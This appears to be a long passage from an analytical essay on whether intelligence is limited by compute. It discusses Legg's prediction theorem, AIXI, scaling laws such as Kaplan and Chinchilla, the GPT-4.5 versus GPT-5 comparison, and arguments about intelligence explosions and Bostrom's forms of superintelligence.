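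To show that finite machines fall short, we need tasks that no program on a small machine can do. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that such tasks exist in sequence prediction. A predictor sees the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the only limit is the length of the program.

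The proof begins by constructing, for any given predictor, an infinite sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. Each term is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier terms. The sequence isn't very complicated, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long, the generating program might need 1,050 bits.

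If a predictor can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits, then the sequence designed to defeat it must take more than n bits to describe. Describing that sequence takes only slightly more bits than the predictor does, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long. No short program can therefore learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, though it can learn some very complicated ones. For instance, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however irregular its beginning. Legg also proved that for any n, there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn, though one only slightly longer can. The argument depends on a task like this, which no program that fits on the smaller machine can learn.

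The result also holds when we count time as well as length. If a predictor uses t steps for each prediction, generating a sequence that it always gets wrong takes only slightly more than t steps per symbol, because flipping each predicted bit adds almost no computation.

Legg's theorem shows that a finite machine falls short somewhere, but the shortfall could be too small to matter. Hardly anything in nature is designed to defeat a particular predictor, though an opponent in a competition might be, if it had a copy of the predictor and a little more compute. The Legg-Hutter score also gives practically no weight to a task that needs a million-bit description. Larger shortfalls come from tasks that are short to describe but take a very long time to compute, such as perfect chess.

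### AIXI, with and without a time limit

AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, has no compute limit. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because there are infinitely many such programs and there is no general method for telling which ones will run forever without producing anything.

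In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter describes how AIXI would learn chess. It would begin by making illegal moves and losing every game. After learning the legal moves, it would learn which positions lead to defeat and try to prolong its losing games. Once it learned what counted as a win, it would search every line of play and beat all grandmasters. AIXI would be just as effective at the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. If it knew the distances, it would check every route before giving its first answer. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes through 60 cities, and Hutter calls this solution "unacceptable from a performance perspective".

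He also designed a version that a computer could run, now known as AIXItl. The t is the number of steps allowed in each cycle, and the l is the maximum length of a program in bits. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and follows the one that promises the most reward. Since a program could promise too much, AIXItl considers only programs for which it has found a proof that their promises aren't exaggerated. It is then at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The time needed for each cycle is about

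2^l × t

The search for proofs requires further computation. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also by Hutter, gives this amount as proportional to P² × 2^P, where P is the maximum length of a proof.

Suppose each program needs only one operation. If l is 80 bits, or ten characters of text, each cycle takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as it took to train the 100-billion-parameter model. If l is 400 bits, or 50 characters, each cycle takes 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ operations. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated an upper bound on the operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed since it began, which Özkural gives as 10¹²⁰.

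Özkural used that figure to calculate how much a learner with no prior knowledge could be sure of discovering. If the learner finds patterns by trying out programs, each additional bit in a pattern's shortest description doubles the time needed. Even if checking each candidate took one step, a search that used the universe's entire computation would be guaranteed to find only patterns with descriptions of up to about 398 bits. Finding patterns with longer descriptions would take luck or prior knowledge. He concludes that learning has to be incremental, with each discovery making the next one easier to find.

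Hutter wrote that the best result he could think of would be a system that needs only t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as any other program with t steps. A bounded-optimal program meets that standard on its own machine, for the environments it was chosen for. AIXItl takes 2^l times as long because it isn't given the best program in advance. This shows that an exhaustive search for good programs takes an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't show that running a good program must.

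Like AIXI's score, AIXItl's guarantee depends on the choice of reference computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a bad choice, AIXI may never settle on the best behaviour, though adding ways to explore can help. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a case in which AIXItl never takes any action.

### A table of all the answers

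A hypothetical machine stores an excellent answer to every possible question. When someone types a question, it finds and prints the right entry. The machine appears very intelligent yet does almost no computation, which seems to contradict the idea that intelligence requires compute.

The first difficulty is the size of the table. If the machine recognises 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible questions of 20 tokens. The whole universe has only about 10⁹⁰ bits available, by the estimate from Lloyd that Özkural quotes. Most of those questions would be gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10⁴⁰ questions. With one bit per answer, stored as densely as in Lloyd's ultimate laptop, the table would have a mass of almost 500 million kilograms.

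The second difficulty is that the table has to be filled in before the first question arrives, and unless the answers are right by luck, working them out takes computation. If a language model wrote the answers at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a single token for each of the 10⁴⁰ questions would take 2 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Small tables of this kind exist. For example, chess programs use precomputed tables of perfect moves for positions with only a few pieces left. A language model is somewhere between a table and a calculation. Its parameters store the results of an enormous training computation, so it needs comparatively little compute for each token. Counting only the inference compute therefore greatly underestimates the compute needed to make the model that capable.

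A claim about intelligence "with a given amount of compute" has to specify the memory and the earlier computation as well as the operations for each answer. The best program that could exist on a machine depends only on the memory and running time available, because it doesn't matter how the program was produced. Even a table filled in correctly by chance would count if it fitted in the memory. If we want the best program that someone could actually produce with a given amount of compute, we also have to count the search or training that led to it. That program can't be more intelligent than the best possible one and may be far less so. The same choice arises with Perrier's formula, because a lookup table would appear to get an enormous amount of intelligence from each operation unless we included the computation used to fill it.

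Some researchers would say that the table isn't intelligent. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, observes that a lookup table can make accurate predictions if it already contains every example. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn efficiently what caused the examples and to adapt to new situations, and the table does neither. On this view, the table isn't a counterexample, because the intelligence belonged to whoever filled it in.

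### Whether hard problems defeat every mind

A more ambitious argument uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, every known method that always finds the exact answer takes time that grows exponentially with size. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ operations. If a computer can solve problems up to size 50 in a given time, one a thousand times as fast can solve them only up to about size 60. If most useful tasks are like this, a superintelligent machine would be only slightly better at them than we are.

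The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to the design of minds. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 can design a mind of 1. An AI twice as intelligent as the team could design a mind of only √2, or about 1.4, 70% of its own level. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold made the related argument that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be difficult for computers.

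Gwern Branwen replies to Naam and Myhrvold in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He finds Naam's model strange because an AI could always copy itself, producing a mind 100% as intelligent. He also points out that chess and Go are computationally hard in the way Myhrvold describes, yet computers now play both better than any human.

Much of Branwen's reply is that complexity results usually describe the worst case for methods that must solve every version of a problem exactly, and real tasks rarely require all of that. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, but programs have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum. Branwen adds that people can often change the problem itself, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor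 vision to follow.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two programs' running times can grow at the same exponential rate even if one program is a million times as fast as the other. A small advantage on each decision can also have large effects when it accumulates or when competitors are close. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs of 2016. Elo's formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If we treat that as its chance of winning, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

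Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, says that this would limit all classical digital computers, and plausibly human brains too, but implies nothing about the difference between them. To outdo humans, a machine needs only shortcuts that are better than the ones evolution gave us, even if they are still imperfect.

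Some of the supposed barriers are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about true-or-false conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it. If one of these is correct, some problems are easier than most researchers assumed, although a method that is faster in theory may still be too slow to use.

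Branwen argues that a powerful AI could solve problems that need much more computation by getting thousands or millions of times more hardware, and he criticises Naam for assuming fixed resources. This reply doesn't apply when we ask about the most intelligent program that a given machine can run, because that question fixes the hardware. His points about approximation, special cases and constant factors still apply, and they are enough to refute the claim that hard problems keep every machine near the human level. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. That conclusion supports the compute bound, but it doesn't establish how far above the human level the bound is.

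### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett argues that the idea of intelligent software, which this whole discussion relies on, is flawed because a program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and different hardware can interpret the same program differently. He calls the idea "computational dualism", comparing it to Descartes's theory that the mind is separate from the body. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware or interpreter, and f₃ the environment, then the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). It depends on f₂(f₁), the software as the hardware interprets it, so a claim about how well f₁ performs on its own is subjective. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's result about the choice of reference computer.

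Bennett proposes to describe the mind as part of its environment. On this account, someone who solves a problem with pen and paper is thinking partly with the pen and paper. Any physical system has a finite number of configurations, so it can express only a finite set of statements, including rules for behaviour. Bennett calls a rule weaker if it leaves more possibilities open. He argues that a learner should choose the weakest rule that gives the right results on the examples it has seen, because that rule is the most likely to work on new tasks. He says that, for a fixed physical system, a learner that always does this reaches the upper limit of intelligent behaviour. He expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than theories of pure software suggest.

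Bennett's position therefore includes its own ceiling, which depends on the physical system and on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption by saying that any other choice would mean the environment favors some goals over others. But many possible tasks interest no one, and weighting tasks differently could make a different learning rule the best one.

His objection is strong against the claim that a program has a certain intelligence whatever it runs on. It is much weaker against Russell and Subramanian's definition, which already assigns the score V(l, M, **E**) to a program and a machine together. We can also restate the argument for a ceiling without mentioning software. A finite machine has finitely many possible configurations, and at least one of them does best.

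The objection does show that the phrase "intelligence per unit of compute" is ambiguous, because a FLOP count doesn't specify a machine. Two computers can perform the same number of operations per second even if one has a thousand times as much memory, or if one runs a single long chain of steps and the other runs a million short chains in parallel. The best program for the first will often be useless on the second, and the highest scores the two can reach may be very different.

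## What happens when compute is added

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to examine how much ordinary programs improve when given more compute.

### Five fields with long records

The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019, and the analysis of Go programs starts in 1990. The weather measure compares the temperatures forecast by the US agency NOAA with the actual ones. Protein-folding programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how closely the prediction matches the real shape. The oil measure is the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, with the long-run trend removed because the easiest sites had gradually run out.

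In each field they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

so b is the gain from ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
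| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five fields, steady gains took exponentially more computing power. A chess program with ten times the computing power of its predecessor would lead it by 242 Elo points, which means an expected score of about 80% against it. The next program would need a hundred times the original computing power to have the same advantage over the second.

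If each player in a chess game has 10 possible moves in every position, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Each extra move multiplies the compute needed by ten. If each extra move also adds about the same amount of playing strength, the program's Elo rating will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. That range measures how closely performance and computing power moved together, not how much of the progress computing power caused. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone also includes part of their effect. The chess figure would leave only 12% for everything else, including software, which seems too low. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a finding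 that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

Some of the data are also thin. The researchers reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the computing power for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies, but dropped two for lack of data and Chevron because its figures looked implausible.

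There is better evidence that computing power caused at least some of the progress. Weather forecasters can test the effect of a faster computer by allowing two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one. When planning the hardware for the match against Kasparov, Deep Blue's builders expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, close to the 242 in the historical record.

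The exact shape of the relationship is less certain. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which described the data about as well as logarithms did. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, so small that the two curves look almost the same over the range studied. Neither curve can continue forever on a scale with a maximum. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, BP would go from never finding oil to always finding it with about 200 times as much.

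### Scaling laws for language models

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train many models by the same method and change only the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50%, and 0 for one that always gave it a probability of 100%.

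Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided training compute C well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the developers split the text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network mattered much less, and making it up to 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted it had to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

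It has to flatten out because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor couldn't know which name a novelist will choose for a new character. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this in their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss of a model with N parameters that its developers trained on D tokens.
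- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because of the unpredictability of the text.
- A / N^α is the extra loss because the model has a limited number of parameters.
- B / D^β is the extra loss because it has learned from a limited amount of text.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that a bigger model and more text can remove. E is the task ceiling for predicting this kind of text, in the same sense as the task ceiling for games.

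Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Even with the same architecture and the same number of FLOP, a developer can waste much of the compute by dividing it badly between model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later work that traced the disagreement between the two groups to technical choices,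 such as whether to count all of a model's parameters, and finds that the advice from the Chinchilla study is still sound.

The numbers in the formula needed correcting, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fit was poor. The procedure that searched for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding the published values made matters worse. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens for each parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected fit also gives about 20:

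L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

From this we can work out the effect of compute. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times as much has to divide the factor of ten between N and D. The best division makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is then proportional to

C^(−αβ / (α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

**A tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss**, since 10^−0.178 is about 0.66. With the original fit, it would remove 30%.

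The 100-billion-parameter model that cost 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train makes a convenient starting point. The table increases its parameters and tokens equally.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.138 | 1.955 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 320 billion | 6.3 trillion | 0.092 | 1.909 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.061 | 1.878 |
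| 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 trillion | 63 trillion | 0.040 | 1.858 |

The first tenfold increase removes a third of the reducible loss but only 2.4% of the total. The loss is an average per token, so small differences add up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a reduction of 0.046 per token means the larger model assigns the true text about 100 times the probability that the smaller one does.

These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. They also depend heavily on E, the estimated loss of a perfect predictor. The standard error of E is 0.03, almost as large as the reducible loss in the last row. The formula is therefore a much better guide to the effect of adding compute than to how far the largest models are from perfect prediction.

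### Intelligence as a logarithm

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, generalized from results like these in *Three Observations*. He wrote that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that developers could apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains.

The scaling law supports this claim only if intelligence is measured on a suitable scale. The loss itself falls by less each time, with successive tenfold increases in compute lowering it by 0.046, 0.031 and 0.020 in the table, whereas a logarithmic relationship would make these steps equal. But each increase removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so if we define intelligence as minus the logarithm of the reducible loss, it rises by the same amount each time, as Altman says. The law is no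 reason to prefer that definition, and a low loss at predicting text isn't the same as skill at mathematics or running a company.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the returns are roughly logarithmic but thinks people should find this less impressive. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he discusses a chart that OpenAI published for o1, one of its first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rises in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the last. When a method needs exponentially more compute for linear gains, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that it is close to brute force. OpenAI's GPT series followed a similar pattern. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each visibly better than the model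 before, but each used about 70 times as much compute.

Using the exponent of 0.050 in Kaplan's power law, Ord calculates that halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. He repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

The million-fold figure depends on what counts as error. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it implies that enough compute could remove all of the loss. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, and no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.955. The reducible part is a fairer measure of a model's mistakes, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute. That is still a large increase, so Ord's general criticism holds, but it is 20,000 times smaller than the original figure. Ord also points out that the loss in the Chinchilla experiments falls more slowly than a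 power law predicts. A floor would cause this slowdown even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law.

Ord thinks better algorithms don't improve the poor returns to extra compute, because they reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by the same factor. This may be right for many small improvements, but it doesn't fit the change from LSTMs to transformers, where Gundlach and colleagues found larger reductions in compute for harder targets.

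*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) explains continued progress differently. It treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the abstract work that the model does, whatever equipment carries it out. On this reading, how hard progress is depends on both the exponent and how efficiently developers turn physical resources into logical compute. Developers can keep making progress despite diminishing returns if each unit of logical compute takes fewer and fewer physical resources.

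Altman and Ord partly agree about the value of more intelligence. Altman claims, without giving a derivation, that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. Ord agrees that the value of AI could rise much faster than the usual measures of its quality, particularly if it can replace a large share of human labour. So far companies have kept paying. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending shows what investors expect to earn, but not whether they will earn it.

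### Capability and training compute since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check on the logarithm claim. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives a similar rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a range of 13 to 18. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Exponential growth in compute alongside linear growth in the index fits Altman's rule, and would mean about 20 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute.

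But the highest-scoring models often didn't have the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with an ECI of 147. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122. If training compute alone had caused that 25-point difference, a tenfold increase would add more than 50 points instead of 20.

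Most of the difference must therefore have other causes. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, less than half the rate for the whole field. Reasoning models use new training methods and more inference compute, so the ECI trend combines the effects of better software, more training and longer thinking. Dividing that trend by the growth in training compute doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

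The Llama 3 models come closer to a fair test. Meta released eight text-only versions in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so the methods probably changed little between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, and from that how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times its pre-training compute should be. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had roughly that much compute and did as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better.

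### Why GPT-5 could be better with less

GPT-4.5 nevertheless disappointed many people. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT as for the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. It would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

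Developers train a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. During post-training, developers make it more useful, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training, which produced the reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance.

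Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of the saving. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it with older methods. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The size of the saving depends on the benchmark, and the estimate comes from limited data.

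OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself, or to an even larger model. Epoch AI gives several likely reasons why it didn't:

- Post-training on this scale required many experiments, which take more time and compute with a larger model.
- It also required high-quality problems for the model to practise on, and these take time to design and collect.
- Competitors were putting OpenAI under pressure to release something soon, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding.

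Size had other drawbacks too. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster of computers had enough capacity to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the work across several. OpenAI then charged 15 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, a smaller model, and 10 times as much per output token.

The Llama comparison suggests that scaling still worked, although some people took all this as proof that it had stopped. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its extra pre-training, but OpenAI had found a method that gave a better return. Because the method changed, the case doesn't contradict the claim that more compute raises intelligence when the method stays the same. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, it also shows that GPT-4.5's training compute could have produced a much better model.

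The comparison counts only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If those experiments produced the better methods, OpenAI had already used some of the compute it appeared to save. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

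Epoch AI also expected the shortcut to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts with a hundredth of the compute used in pre-training would match it in eight months, and further increases would make the whole training run much more expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

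### A unit that works only locally

If more compute makes a model better, training FLOP might serve as a measure of intelligence among models that share an architecture and a way of training. It might rank transformers against each other without telling us anything about elephants or an AI system with a completely different design. Similarly, dollars are a fair measure of wealth within one country at one time, but a poor way to compare people across centuries. Brain size or neuron count might also rank closely related species by intelligence, though much more roughly.

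This local claim has good support. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers normally measure scaling laws with architecture and training data held fixed, and that the fitted numbers can change with the type of network and range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the power law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Genewein and colleagues mention cases where simple scaling laws break down altogether.

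The unit may work only in a very narrow range of cases. Gopher and Chinchilla were both transformers and used the same compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better, so the claim has to assume that developers divide their compute well. GPT-5 is a harder case for the claim. Defenders of the local unit have argued that a model gets practically all of its intelligence from pre-training, because more than 99.9% of the FLOP go into that stage. On this view, post-training only makes the intelligence easier to use, which would explain why some small, carefully tuned chatbots compete well with much larger ones.

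That position was reasonable when post-training mainly taught models to follow instructions, but it is much harder to defend now that extra post-training can replace nine-tenths of the pre-training without reducing performance. Someone could still say that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent and GPT-5 only more useful, but then intelligence would no longer mean success at tasks, and it would be hard to find a test that could disprove the claim. FLOP are a reasonable guide to the relative ability of the Llama 3 models, but they put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, flagship models that OpenAI released six months apart, in the wrong order.

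### Diminishing returns and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good imagined an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make this unlikely. If each equal step in intelligence takes several times as much compute as the last, AI systems would have to speed up their own improvement enormously for the steps to keep coming faster. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger, so that mathematically the quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

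Suppose intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds one unit. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would add one unit a year. For the gain to double every year, effective compute would have to grow tenfold in the first year, 100-fold in the second, 10,000-fold in the third and 100-million-fold in the fourth, a total of 15 orders of magnitude. Conventional chips can become only about 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit, so the rest would have to come from better software or a vast number of extra chips.

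This makes an explosion look difficult, but logarithmic returns don't rule one out on their own. If I is the natural logarithm of effective compute, then I rises each year by exactly the growth rate of effective compute, g:

dI/dt = g

If g stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If more intelligent systems do faster research and g rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows exponentially. If g rises with the square of I, growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that research won't speed up that much. This is plausible because good ideas may become harder to find and experiments still need time and chips. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to eventually turn any explosion into an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when.

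Another reply accepts that intelligence grows slowly but questions whether this matters. A small reduction in error can carry a system past the threshold for doing something new. In a 100-step task where a single mistake ruins the result, an AI system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time. If ten times the compute removes about a third of its mistakes, as it does with the reducible loss, the system succeeds 52% of the time and can handle tasks about one and a half times as long at the original success rate. Real systems can often notice and correct their mistakes, and the loss on text isn't an error rate per step, so these numbers only illustrate how the gains could accumulate.

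*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives an example where the threshold would matter much more. Few people would spend $100,000 instead of $100 on a single question if the answer were only slightly better. But if the more expensive attempt could solve an open research problem, it might be a bargain. The post's author isn't sure which of these situations we are in.

Thresholds don't remove the diminishing returns. In the 100-step example, the system still needs ten times the compute for tasks one and a half times as long. A developer just below a threshold may gain a lot from the next tenfold increase, but one far below it may make several such increases and see hardly any benefit. Scaling laws can predict the next model's loss fairly well, but they don't predict where the thresholds are.

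## Speed of thought and quality of thought

Suppose a developer moves a trained AI model to chips that are ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The model gives the same answers in a tenth of the time. It uses ten times as many FLOP/s but the same number of FLOP for each answer, so its intelligence per unit of compute hasn't changed. People disagree about whether the added speed makes it more intelligent.

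### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions, which amount to this:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields.
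- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a quality superintelligence is "smarter" than humans in the sense that it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. It needn't be better or faster at the tasks humans can already do. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals.

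Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is about right, since eight hours at that speed equal some 900 years of uninterrupted thought. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines the 10,000-fold emulation watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, but this is slightly exaggerated, because a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds and would feel like an hour and a quarter.

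Making one mind faster usually helps more than adding minds. Someone who thought and acted ten times as fast as normal would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. A group can work in parallel only on tasks that it can divide, and it loses time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. Groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but according to the summary, one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This assumes that a single mind would think of all the approaches that ten people would, which is far from obvious.

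Bostrom also thinks the three forms differ in direct reach, because they suit different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others. If he is right, the differences between the forms matter less in the long run, but this depends on whether a merely fast mind can work out how to build a better one.

### Two kinds of explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers separates speed from intelligence in the same way when he discusses runaway progress. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion", an argument that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months,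 and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, a speed explosion reaches infinite speed after four years, but no designer ever has a better idea than the first designers could have had. In Good's intelligence explosion, the designers themselves become more intelligent. Chalmers calls the two explosions logically independent because either could happen without the other.

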